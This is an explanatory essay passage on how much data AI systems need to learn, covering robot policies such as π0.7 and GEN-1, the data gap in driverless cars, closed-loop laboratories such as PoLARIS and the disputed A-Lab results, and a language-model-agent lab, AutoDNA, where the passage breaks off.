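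EMPA and Tycho support the post's view because they combine strong priors with known kinds of planning and learn simple games about as quickly as people, or faster. But EMPA's priors came from its programmers, and Tycho's came from a language model's enormous training data. If the brain acquires comparable priors from much less data, it may still have a better algorithm for acquiring them. The post also concedes that no one has built a world model general enough for a language model to practise all its tasks in. Its explanation therefore depends on combining methods that researchers have mostly tested separately and in small settings.

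The experiments support the post's claim that known methods save data by using more computation. Feigenbaum and colleagues used eight times as much computation to raise a score by 14%, and *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) finds that EfficientZero V2 and BBF make poor use of running time. But an undiscovered method might not need the extra computation. Byrnes says he based his guess about the graphics card mainly on an estimate of how much computation the brain does, so evidence about sample efficiency can't settle whether the guess is right.

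Bouchard's conclusion follows only if general AI must learn as efficiently as people do, or if a better algorithm would take a long time to find. The post argues that even a model that needs 100 times as much data as a person could automate many jobs, because developers can train it once and run many copies. This is a good reply for jobs that are similar across workplaces, but a weaker one for jobs in which each new situation requires learning that the copies can't share. If Byrnes is right that a better algorithm exists, the size of the gap in learning efficiency doesn't show how soon someone will find it.

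## How much physical experience robots need

Unlike a game-playing agent, a robot that folds real shirts can't practise faster than real time. If each fold takes a minute, a robot that never stops gets 1,440 attempts a day, and someone has to crumple the shirt again after each one. Developers therefore want robots to learn most of a task before they practise it.

### From a demonstration to a folded shirt

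Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence.

Its training starts with teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. An operator folds a shirt with the robot's two arms while the system records camera images, joint positions and the operator's commands. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a one-minute fold produces 3,000. Annotators later describe each stage, score the fold from 1 to 5 and mark any mistakes.

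Most of the network's starting weights come from Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter Google model that was trained on pictures and text. The network can presumably already tell a sleeve from a collar, so the demonstrations mainly have to teach it how to move.

A smaller network, the action expert, produces the movements. Suppose half the operators reach first for a sleeve 10 cm to the left, and the other half for a sleeve 10 cm to the right. A network that minimised its average squared error would reach for the middle, where nobody grasped the shirt. The action expert avoids this with a method called flow matching. In its usual form, training mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε,

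x = τa + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, it starts from new noise and follows its predictions for five steps, which takes it to the left sleeve on some attempts and the right sleeve on others.

The result is a chunk of 50 commands, or one second of movement. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model produces a new chunk from fresh images, so the robot can correct its movements two or three times a second.

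Copying good demonstrations gives a policy few examples of how to recover from mistakes. If folding a shirt takes 60 movements and each has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, the robot finishes about 55% of shirts. If the chance is 0.1%, it finishes about 94%. Practice helps reduce these errors. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, which learned from its own attempts. People took over when the robot was going wrong, and a second network estimated how close the robot was to finishing. The policy then learned to favour movements that had brought the robot closer to finishing than expected.

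Ai and colleagues added recordings of these practised robots to π0.7's training data, along with failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations. To stop the model from copying the failures, they labelled each recording with its speed, quality score and mistakes, and included these labels in the model's input. When the robot works, its instructions always specify quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry experiment, models trained with the labels kept improving as the researchers added poorer demonstrations, while models trained without them could get worse. The finished π0.7 matched separate models that had practised making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and it completed more boxes and mixed laundry per hour.

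### What each source of data lacks

| Source | Cost | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour recorded | Natural speed, and usually the feel of the object |
| Video from people's head cameras | Low | The robot's body, motor commands and forces |
| People using handheld grippers | Lower than teleoperation | The rest of the robot's body |
| Simulation | Low per attempt once the simulator exists | Accurate friction, cloth and contact |
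| The robot's own trials | Robot time, resets, breakages and a way to judge success | Useful successes, if the robot starts out badly |

Teleoperation records the right body doing the right task, but it is hard to scale up. In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained* (2026), the University of Alberta roboticist Jun Jin mentions 40 training centres that local governments in China have funded to relieve the shortage of robot data. According to Generalist, a robotics company, operators also move slowly because they can't feel forces, face delays and often can't see well.

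Video from the wearer's point of view is much easier to collect, although there is far less of it than ordinary captioned pictures. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) describes Ego4D, the largest collection, which has 3,670 hours of video from 931 people. The camera jolts with the wearer's head, and hands often hide the objects they hold. The EgoMimic project added 3D hand tracking and trained one policy on both human and robot recordings, which improved the policy's performance on long tasks. Generalist gives people wearable devices, including pairs of handheld grippers, to record how a gripper moves without a robot.

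Simulation can supply far more attempts than either. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The researchers kept changing the simulated friction, sizes and weights so that the policy would also work on the real hand. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time after a moderate scramble and 20% after the hardest ones. A shirt is harder to simulate than a rigid cube because it bends and catches in so many ways.

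A robot's own trials reveal the mistakes its current policy makes. They can also be efficient when the robot already has some skill. Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that a few hours of practice were enough to speed up precise tasks. The DayDreamer robot learned to walk in about an hour without any demonstrations, but a small robot falling over is a less serious mistake than a robot tearing a customer's shirt.

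### Planning with a robot world model

A robot can also use a world model to compare possible movements before it makes one. Meta trained one such model, V-JEPA 2 (2025), on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how a robot's movements change what the camera sees.

The system plans from a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. It converts the goal picture and the current camera view into lists of numbers that summarise what each shows. It then tries sequences of movements in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It makes the first movement in that sequence, then plans again from the new camera view.

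Meta tested its model on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. The arms picked up and moved a cup on 80% of attempts and a box on 65%. These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate goals, and each movement took about 16 seconds to plan, so a longer task such as folding a shirt would take a very long time.

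π0.7 uses a world model differently. An image generator with 14 billion parameters draws what the cameras should see a few seconds later, and the policy works out how to get there. This helped when Ai and colleagues asked a robot to take food from a microwave to a fridge, although its training data for that task contained only the opposite journey. The generator had learned from a great deal of web data, so it could draw a result that the robot had never produced.

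### Hours of data and hours for a new task

Generalist has published the largest figures for training on physical activity. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes a model that learned from 270,000 hours of recordings. The company found that its error in predicting the next movement on a new task followed

L(D) = (D₀ / D)ᵃ,

where D is the amount of pretraining data, and D₀ and a are constants for that task. Under this formula, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. If a were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would cut the error by 7%, and ten times as much data would cut it by 21%. Small models stopped benefiting from more data earlier than large ones did.

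Success on real robots is more informative than prediction error, because a robot can still fail to fold a shirt even if its model has a lower prediction error. In the table, "data for the task" means the data developers added after general training.

| Model | General training | Data for the task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics, March 2025 | Thousands of hours of teleoperation, plus web data | Up to 100 demonstrations | Over 70% on 7 of 8 short tasks |
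| GEN-0, November 2025 | 270,000 hours | Over 550 hours | Up to 99% in some cases |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Over 500,000 hours | About 1 hour of robot data | 99% on average |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Mixed robot, human and web data | None | 60 to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or robots |
| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | Over 8 months of training | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% on average over 10 tasks |
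| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | The same | 5 minutes | 83% on average |

All of these figures come from the developers' own tests, mostly on tasks they chose, and no outside group has confirmed the results. The tasks also differ too much to rank the companies using this table.

GEN-1's 99% average success rate covers few tasks. Generalist gives full comparisons for three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. The averages across these tasks match the company's headline figures of 19% without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. Generalist says some tasks it tried did not reach 99%. Its robot folded 86 T-shirts in a row, which a robot that succeeds on 99% of shirts would do 42% of the time.

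GEN-1's pretraining recordings contained no robots, so it had to learn both the task and the body it was using in about an hour. On the vacuum task, a network without pretraining succeeded 2% of the time. Pretraining on experience from a different body therefore seems to greatly reduce the practice a robot needs.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that learns a task in context from one demonstration, which consists of sensor recordings and movements instead of text. The demonstration can even come from a simulator, although the model never trained on simulated data. With five minutes of demonstrations and ten updates to its weights, its success rate rose to 83%. The tasks were short, such as unzipping a pouch or opening a jar, and the company says skills learned from one demonstration fail more easily. Folding a whole shirt would be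 a harder test because the demonstration would have to fit into the model's 30 seconds of memory.

### Unfamiliar homes and unfamiliar robots

Robots used to work best in the room where developers had recorded the demonstrations. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its robot control model, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data. The company had trained the model on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in around 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web. The model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in the new homes, but the company called it "far from perfect".

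Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, where it followed instructions far better than π0.5 had. They measured the share of instructions the robot carried out, with three to six instructions per job. A robot that followed 90% of instructions would complete a six-step job without error only 53% of the time, so this measure makes a robot look more useful than it would be to someone who wanted the whole kitchen tidy.

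The researchers also tested shirt folding on the UR5e, a much larger and heavier arm than the small, light ones used for most of the folding demonstrations. No folding demonstrations used the UR5e. Operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 reached straight down instead, which suits that arm better. It folded the shirt in 80% of attempts.

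It is hard to know how new such tasks are. π0.7 could put a sweet potato in an air fryer when a person gave it step-by-step instructions, although Ai and colleagues hadn't collected recordings of a robot doing this. But similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from other groups, and the researchers concede that their dataset is too large and varied to establish which skills are unseen. This makes the results weaker evidence of learning something new, but a robot that can combine familiar skills would still need less practice in a new home.

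Serving customers places greater demands on robots. A partner of Physical Intelligence uses the company's models to fold laundry in homes and laundromats, where garments vary widely in size, fabric and shape. On a page published by Physical Intelligence, the partner reports better folds, faster work and fewer interventions by its remote staff. People still step in, however, and the partner is not a neutral judge.

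### Whether there is a data shortage

The roboticist Ken Goldberg put the shortage of robot training data at 100,000 years in a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*. That is roughly how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Reading 15 trillion tokens at 240 words a minute would take about 89,000 years without a break. Robots have no comparable store of recorded movement. Goldberg recommends that developers first use conventional engineering to make robots useful, then collect data as the robots work.

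A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, about 1,750 times GEN-1's half a million. Collecting that much data at the rate Generalist reported in 2025, 10,000 new hours a week, would take almost 1,700 years. GEN-0 kept improving with more pretraining data and did best with over 550 hours of task data, so Generalist's own results don't support its 2025 claim that robotics was "no longer limited by data".

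The better reply to Goldberg is that reading time may be the wrong target for how much data robots need. An hour of reading contains about 14,000 words, whereas an hour of robot data contains video and up to 180,000 commands. People also learn to use their hands in far less than 100,000 years. An eighteen-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, and GEN-1 has learned from nearly five times as many, all recordings of people doing things. For language, the corresponding ratio was at least 100,000. Although the gap in hours is small by comparison, it still needs explaining, because GEN-1 can do much less with its grippers than an eighteen-year-old can with her hands.

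The variety of the recordings matters as well as the total amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth. So another thousand hours of folding the same shirt would probably add little.

Jin doubts that any amount of pretraining will be enough, because small changes in friction, lighting or layout can make a familiar task new. One of his projects used software to steer a trained policy around obstacles that weren't in its training. Gentle steering didn't move the arm far enough, while strong steering produced movements unlike anything the policy had learned. Jin concludes that robots must keep learning from experience after training.

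He also claims that only real robot data greatly improve vision-language-action models, and that simulation and data from other domains don't really help. He cites π0, an early Physical Intelligence model, for which about 95% of the training data came from the company's own robots. That figure reflects the company's choice of data and doesn't show how well another mixture would have worked. GEN-1's results are evidence against the claim, since all its pretraining data came from people. His case for continued learning is stronger, because π0.7 did worse without recordings of earlier robots at work.

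### Are robots short of skill or short of hands?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that robots are limited by learning. A person can learn to teleoperate almost any robot arm or humanoid within hours. If the machine can do useful work under human control, its motors and grippers must be good enough, and the missing part is the policy.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that today's humanoids won't become dexterous however much companies spend on training. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch (Fortune, 2025). He also argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded because engineers first found a good way to structure each kind of data (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). Nobody has done this for touch, which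 video of people's hands doesn't record.

Brooks cites an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in about seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she needed about four times as long, although she could still see and move her hand.

In the shirt-folding study, Ai and colleagues asked ten of their best operators to do the task with the UR5e, which none of them had used for it before. They succeeded on 80.6% of attempts, almost exactly the π0.7 policy's rate. The robot's hands were two-fingered grippers, and operators of such systems usually can't feel what the gripper touches. So a robot doesn't need human hands to fold a shirt, and on this task the policy did about as well as these operators on their first attempts.

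This supports Patel's claim about shirts, but gives less support to the claim about learning within hours. The operators had an average of 375 hours of experience with other robots. They had also handled clothes all their lives, so they knew from touch how cloth slides and stretches, even if they couldn't feel it while operating the robot. For some tasks, a robot might therefore need touch data during training even if it could later do them by sight.

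Brooks's argument is strongest for jobs that an expert operator can't do with the same robot, such as finding a key in a full pocket. Researchers could measure the limits of both the hardware and the policy by having operators try a long list of household jobs with the robot. Jobs that no operator could do would show what the hardware lacks, and the policy would still have to learn any that operators could do but it couldn't.

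### Learning to drive

Steering and braking need little dexterity, so driving avoids the problem of robot hands. A teenager who practises for 30 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 900 miles. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, more than 200,000 times as many.

Counting the teenager's earlier life removes much of this difference. By sixteen, she has been awake for about 93,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's autonomous miles would take 6.7 million hours, or about 70 times as long. Patel estimates a gap of 1,000 to 10,000 times even with those sixteen years included. That is too high for Waymo's autonomous miles, but it fits the 10 billion miles Tesla's customers have driven with its supervised system, which at the same speed would take about 3,600 times her waking hours. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would bring its ratio closer to Patel's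 if simulated practice should count.

But the distance a company has driven isn't the distance its system needed to learn. Waymo had covered about 20 million miles on public roads when it opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Many later miles came from carrying passengers, and some distance is necessary just to measure safety. If fatal crashes happen at a rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

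e^(−rn).

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in a 2016 RAND report. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A teenager, by contrast, gets her licence after a short test. Thirty hours of practice doesn't bring her to the standard people expect of a driverless car, since American teenagers have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers.

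The limited memory of a car's computer may also increase the data a driving system needs. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, which could hold 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, even if they left no room for anything else. The brain has about 4,700 times that many synapses. If driving follows a rule like the Chinchilla formula for language models, a network this small needs more miles of training than a larger one to drive equally well, and its size limits how well it can drive no matter how many miles it trains on.

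This explanation is plausible but unproven. Most of a teenager's synapses probably aren't helping her drive, and a formula for predicting text may not apply to traffic. Developers could test the explanation by training a policy too large to run in any car and measuring how much less data it needed to drive well in simulation. A lack of world models is a less likely explanation, since both Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned simulators.

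Byrnes already accounts for the teenager's earlier life. He doubts that any known algorithm, even after years of varied experience, could learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, someone would have used it, because this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He doesn't think the explanation is just that the resulting system would be too large for a car or too expensive to train.

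The argument from what companies haven't done is weaker than it looks, because a company that needs a safe product has little reason to spend years on an experiment in general learning, and nobody has a recording of everything a child saw, felt and did before her first lesson. GEN-1 was trained in a similar way on a small scale, first on broad experience of people's activities and then for about an hour with a robot. It shows that known methods can make brief lessons work for tasks such as folding boxes. Byrnes's challenge still stands for driving, because a driver must cope with dangers that may not appear in her first thousand hours, whereas a box folder meets most of its difficulties within a few hundred boxes.

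## How a closed-loop laboratory chooses its experiments

A laboratory robot usually needs much less skill than one that folds shirts, because it can repeat the same few movements with standard containers. But each experiment takes time and materials, so it helps to choose them well. In a closed-loop laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment from the results of earlier ones and machines carry it out. The idea goes back to at least 1985, according to *Self-Driving Laboratory Optimizes the Lower Critical Solution Temperature of Thermoresponsive Polymers* (2025).

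A recent example is PoLARIS, which researchers at North Carolina State University described in May 2026. It makes nanoplatelets, sheet-like crystals a few billionths of a metre thick that emit light. NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* describes a loop with these steps:

1. **Set a goal and a search space.** The researchers wanted the brightest nanoplatelets they could get without lead or other heavy metals. They picked the ingredients and let the software vary the amounts, temperature and reaction time.
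2. **Fit a model.** The software uses the results so far to predict how bright the product of each untested recipe would be.
3. **Choose.** It picks a recipe to try next.
4. **Make.** The ingredients react inside a tiny flowing droplet.
5. **Measure.** Instruments record the light the product emits.
6. **Update.** The software adds the result to its data and returns to step 2.

PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, choosing from billions of possible recipes. NC State calls the resulting nanoplatelets the best in their class. The announcement doesn't compare PoLARIS with the same equipment running random recipes, so it isn't clear how much of the speed came from choosing good experiments rather than from running each one quickly in droplets.

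### Weighing a good prediction against an uncertain one

Many closed-loop laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to weigh each experiment's predicted result against the uncertainty of that prediction. The model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. For each untested recipe, it gives a predicted result and a standard deviation, which measures how far the real result is likely to be from the prediction. The standard deviation is small near recipes the laboratory has already tested and grows further away from them.

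How fast it grows depends on the model's length scale, which is how much a recipe can change before an old result stops being informative. The length scale is part of the model's inductive bias, and a bad setting wastes experiments. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines several length scales. It found the best recipe with 40% fewer trials than two standard ways of setting a single one.

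The software then needs a rule for comparing recipes. A common one is expected improvement. Let f be the best result so far. If a new experiment gives a result above f, the improvement is the difference, and otherwise it is zero. If the possible results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, the average improvement is

EI = (m − f)P(z) + s·p(z), with z = (m − f)/s.

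Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the prediction exceeds the best result so far. P(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, which equals the chance that the experiment's result exceeds f, and p(z) is the height of that curve at z. The first term favours recipes with good predictions and the second favours uncertain ones.

Suppose the brightest sample so far scores 0.85 and the software is choosing between two recipes.

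| Recipe | m | s | z | Chance of beating 0.85 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1 | 84% | 0.05 × 0.841 + 0.05 × 0.242 = 0.054 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.17 | 43% | −0.05 × 0.434 + 0.30 × 0.393 = 0.096 |

The software tries B, although B will probably turn out worse than the best sample so far. A is likely to improve on that sample slightly, while B might improve on it a lot, and a bad result uses up only one experiment. If B scores 0.70, the model's uncertainty about similar recipes falls sharply. With m = 0.70 and s = 0.05, the expected improvement from trying B again is only 0.00002, so the software tries A next. If B scores 1.10 instead, A is no longer worth trying.

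Other rules can lead to different choices. In NC State's *Speeding Up Scientific Discovery* (2026), Milad Abolhasani, who leads the PoLARIS group, describes picking the experiment with "the highest probability of finding the material or molecule we're looking for". This rule picks A if success means any improvement on 0.85, but B if success means a score of at least 1.10, because A would have to score four standard deviations above its prediction to reach that. Another common rule ranks recipes by m + k·s, where people set k, and picks B whenever k is above 0.4.

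### Robots that test hypotheses and robots that mix recipes

Adam, an early closed-loop laboratory, tested explanations instead of looking for the best recipe. Ross King and colleagues got it running at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes its task as finding the genes for certain "orphan" enzymes in yeast. Biologists knew that yeast had these enzymes but not which genes encoded them.

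Adam started with a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes and enzymes. For an enzyme whose yeast gene was unknown, it searched for yeast genes similar to those known to encode the enzyme in other organisms. It tested these candidates by growing yeast. For example, if a strain without a particular gene grows badly until it gets the substance the enzyme helps to make, that gene probably encodes the enzyme.

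According to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, Adam chose experiments to minimise the total cost of identifying all the genes, and people only maintained the machines and restocked supplies. *Representation of research hypotheses* says Adam could start about 1,000 experiments a day and make over 200,000 observations.

King's group had already tested this way of choosing on an earlier robot. In 2004 they reported that the method cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and that it was competitive with people. In 2009 they reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes and found support for 12 of them. The researchers confirmed some of its conclusions by hand. Adam's successor, Eve, looks for drugs, and *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* credits it with finding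 new candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, a parasite that causes malaria.

In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool built a robot that could work in an ordinary laboratory, whereas Adam's developers had to build a laboratory around Adam. The robot is an arm on a wheeled base that carries samples between instruments. The researchers used it to search for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, close to the 100 a day that *Machine learning approaches for electrocatalyst design in water splitting* lists for it. Bayesian optimisation chose the experiments in batches, and the best mixture was six times as active as the starting ones.

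The search had ten variables. Testing every combination of just five settings for each would require 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, experiments, which would take the robot about 300 years at its pace.

### How many experiments the choices save

Nobody would test all 10 million mixtures, so a fairer way to judge the software is to compare it with another way of choosing a limited number. The acceleration factor does this:

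acceleration factor = experiments the reference strategy needs ÷ experiments the loop needs,

where both have to reach the same result. If random choices take 120 experiments to reach a certain brightness and the loop takes 20, the factor is 6.

Six is also the median of 33 values, ranging from 1.3 to 100, that Adesiji and colleagues collected from published studies. They conclude that the factor tends to rise with the number of variables, which makes sense because random choices are less likely to land near the best recipe in a larger space. Grouping their figures gives a less regular pattern.

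| Variables in the search | Values reported | Median acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 7.4 |

The loop seems to help less when there are only a few variables, but these figures don't show the benefit rising further beyond four. They also come from very different problems, so the number of variables may not explain the difference.

The number of experiments a closed-loop laboratory saves depends on how researchers make the comparison. In one study, a system called BEAR searched for the toughest shape for a small 3D-printed structure. It needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid search to match the grid search's best structure. When the target was the best structure BEAR found in a fixed time, it needed 56 times fewer. After the same number of experiments, BEAR's best structure was only about 1.2 times as tough as the grid search's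 best.

Starting data can distort the factor even more. Smart Dope, a system for making light-emitting crystals, matched the best of 150 evenly spread experiments in four rounds, a factor of 37.5. But it had already been trained on those 150 experiments. If those are counted, the loop needed 154 experiments and saved none. The largest factor in the review, 100, came from a simulation based on data from Ada, a laboratory that makes thin films. The loop took 100 simulated steps to match 10,000 random ones.

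The benefit is also temporary. Adesiji and colleagues found that the loop's lead over random choices, measured by how much better its best result is, peaks after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable. By then the loop has made most of its progress, while random choices keep improving. After n random experiments, the best result typically beats a share

0.5^(1/n)

of all possible recipes. This is 93% after 10 experiments and 99.3% after 100. So if one recipe in a hundred is good enough, random choices have an even chance of finding one within 69 tries, and a clever method can't save much. If only one in a million is good enough, it takes about 693,000 tries.

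The median of 6 doesn't show a sixfold gain over a scientist, though, because no competent chemist chooses at random and only one of the 33 values compares an optimiser with people. In that comparison, experts looking for the best temperature for a reaction needed 13 or 14 trials and the optimiser needed 10, a factor of 1.3. The problem had only one variable, which gave the optimiser little chance to do better.

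The acceleration factor also doesn't account for how long each experiment takes. AZoM reports that the automated laboratories at Argonne National Laboratory aren't yet faster than a human scientist, but they can work through the night. A slow machine with a high acceleration factor may therefore get a result later than a fast machine that chooses its experiments badly.

### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

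All of these savings depend on the laboratory measuring its results correctly. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory shows the problems that incorrect measurements can cause. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab tries to make crystals that computer calculations predict to be stable.

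For each target, models trained on published recipes suggest up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. This produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software identifies the crystals in the sample and checks the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of each crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one.

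If the target makes up more than half of the product, the A-Lab counts the attempt as a success and stops. Otherwise it uses what went wrong to choose new ingredients. For example, some ingredients for a calcium iron phosphate first formed two other compounds, which left little energy to drive the final reaction. The A-Lab found a route through a different compound that left almost ten times as much energy, and the yield rose by about 70%.

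The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) checked these and two more that the lab had made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

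Leeman and colleagues' main objection concerns disorder. In an ordered crystal containing two metals, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the two are mixed at random over the same positions. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets contains only ordered structures, because the calculations behind it can't put a fraction of an atom in one place. But many of these metals mix in practice, and the disordered versions were often already known. If the metals scatter X-rays similarly, the two versions can have almost identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues think two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

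They also found that the automated refinement was unreliable. In many cases, known compounds or mixtures of them explained the pattern better than the target did. A good match with the target isn't enough evidence of a new material, because a chemist also has to rule out known materials that could have formed from the same ingredients.

The A-Lab's researchers responded in *Nature* in January 2026 with *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), which says that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They then analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this work, and the article now reports 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%, with "inorganic" in place of "novel" in its title.

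The correction gives up the claim that made the A-Lab famous, but it doesn't accept that most of the products were misidentified. The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. The amended article counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material. The A-Lab could therefore have made 36 of its targets without discovering a new material. The two groups also disagree about the data, since Szymanski and colleagues say that all 36 patterns fit satisfactorily only if the target is included.

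In a closed loop, a false success is worse than a wrong entry in a table, because the software stops looking for a recipe that works. When the target is rare, a larger share of the reported successes are false. Suppose 10 of 100 samples contain the target, and the software detects all 10 but also wrongly reports the target in 10% of the other 90. It will report 19 successes, 9 of them false.

A second kind of measurement can catch errors that repeating the first would miss. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* points out that many autonomous laboratories judge a reaction with a single built-in technique, whereas chemists rarely rely on one measurement. According to a conference abstract from nanoGe, the A-Lab now also uses a form of X-ray spectroscopy that identifies the elements in a sample. The spectroscopy doesn't directly show whether two metals are ordered or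 mixed, and Leeman and colleagues warn that an average composition can mislead if the sample is a mixture.

PoLARIS is less exposed to this problem because its instruments can directly measure its goal, brightness, whereas the A-Lab has to infer what it made. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

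### What people decide, and what they know

People chose the goal, the search space and the measure of success for all these laboratories. In PoLARIS, the researchers ruled out lead through their choice of ingredients. If they had included lead compounds and scored only brightness, nothing would have kept the software from selecting them. Ada's researchers wanted palladium films that conducted well and could be made at low temperatures. They didn't specify how much conductivity they would give up for a lower temperature, so the software mapped the best available trade-offs for people to choose from afterwards.

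A closed-loop laboratory can't find a procedure outside its search space, however well it optimises. The A-Lab heated its samples for only four hours, and its options didn't include regrinding and reheating them. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of its 17 failures. When the researchers reground some of the products and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets. Szymanski and colleagues call this standard procedure, so a chemist would probably have tried it early on.

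Within a fixed search space, software can find good conditions in fewer experiments than experts, although experts may do better at first. Adesiji and colleagues describe a test in which 50 expert chemists and an optimiser tried to raise the yield of the same ten-variable reaction, using previously measured results. Over the first five experiments, the chemists got yields 15% higher. By the fifteenth, the optimiser was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments, it found the best conditions in the data, which none of the chemists found.

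The chemists' early lead presumably came from what they already knew about similar reactions. The optimiser's later lead came from tracking ten variables at once, which is hard by intuition. Which is more sample-efficient therefore depends on how many experiments the laboratory can run. If each one takes a month, it may never get to the fifteenth. In the test, the chemists also had to choose from the fixed list of conditions, so they couldn't propose a different reaction.

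Closed-loop laboratories also rely heavily on prior knowledge. The A-Lab made 30 of its 36 successful targets with recipes suggested by models trained on the literature, and its own cycle of trial and revision added only six. BEAR needed a tenth as many experiments when its model started with information from computer simulations of the structures, a larger saving than the median gain from closing the loop.

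A scientist also applies what she learned from one reaction to the next, while a standard optimiser starts again with each new search space. One remedy is to build up records that later searches can start from. *The Precursor Genome* describes 1,035 reactions between pairs of ingredients that the A-Lab has carried out and recorded in full. The 46 ingredients form exactly 1,035 pairs, so the A-Lab seems to have tested every pair for this project instead of selecting some.

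## Laboratories run by language-model agents

In a laboratory run by language-model agents, one or more language models plan the work and act through software tools, for example by searching papers or sending commands to a robot. They can also turn a written procedure into machine instructions and try to work out what to do when a step fails. Because they are trained on text about many other experiments, they can suggest new ingredients, while a standard optimiser can only find the best amounts of the ingredients it is given.

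### From a typed request to a result

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs experiments on DNA and RNA. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA's first version, in which four agents plan the chemistry and two run the machines.

In one demonstration, a user asked AutoDNA to test eight samples for a particular genetic sequence. The method copies the sequence if it is there, which makes the sample glow. The user wanted a reading every five minutes and told the agents to count anything above 3,000 as positive. The experiment then went through these steps:

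1. **Plan.** A planning agent proposed to mix the ingredients, keep them warm and measure the glow. It didn't search the literature because the procedure was so simple.
2. **Translate.** A programming agent wrote code for the pipettes, robot arms, heater and light sensor. It added a command to close the tubes during heating, although the plan didn't mention lids.
3. **Check.** The same agent noticed that its code would heat and measure empty wells, and added the missing transfer of liquid.
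4. **Run.** Another agent scheduled the machines, ran the code and collected the readings.
5. **Report.** The planning agent told the user that samples 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 were positive.

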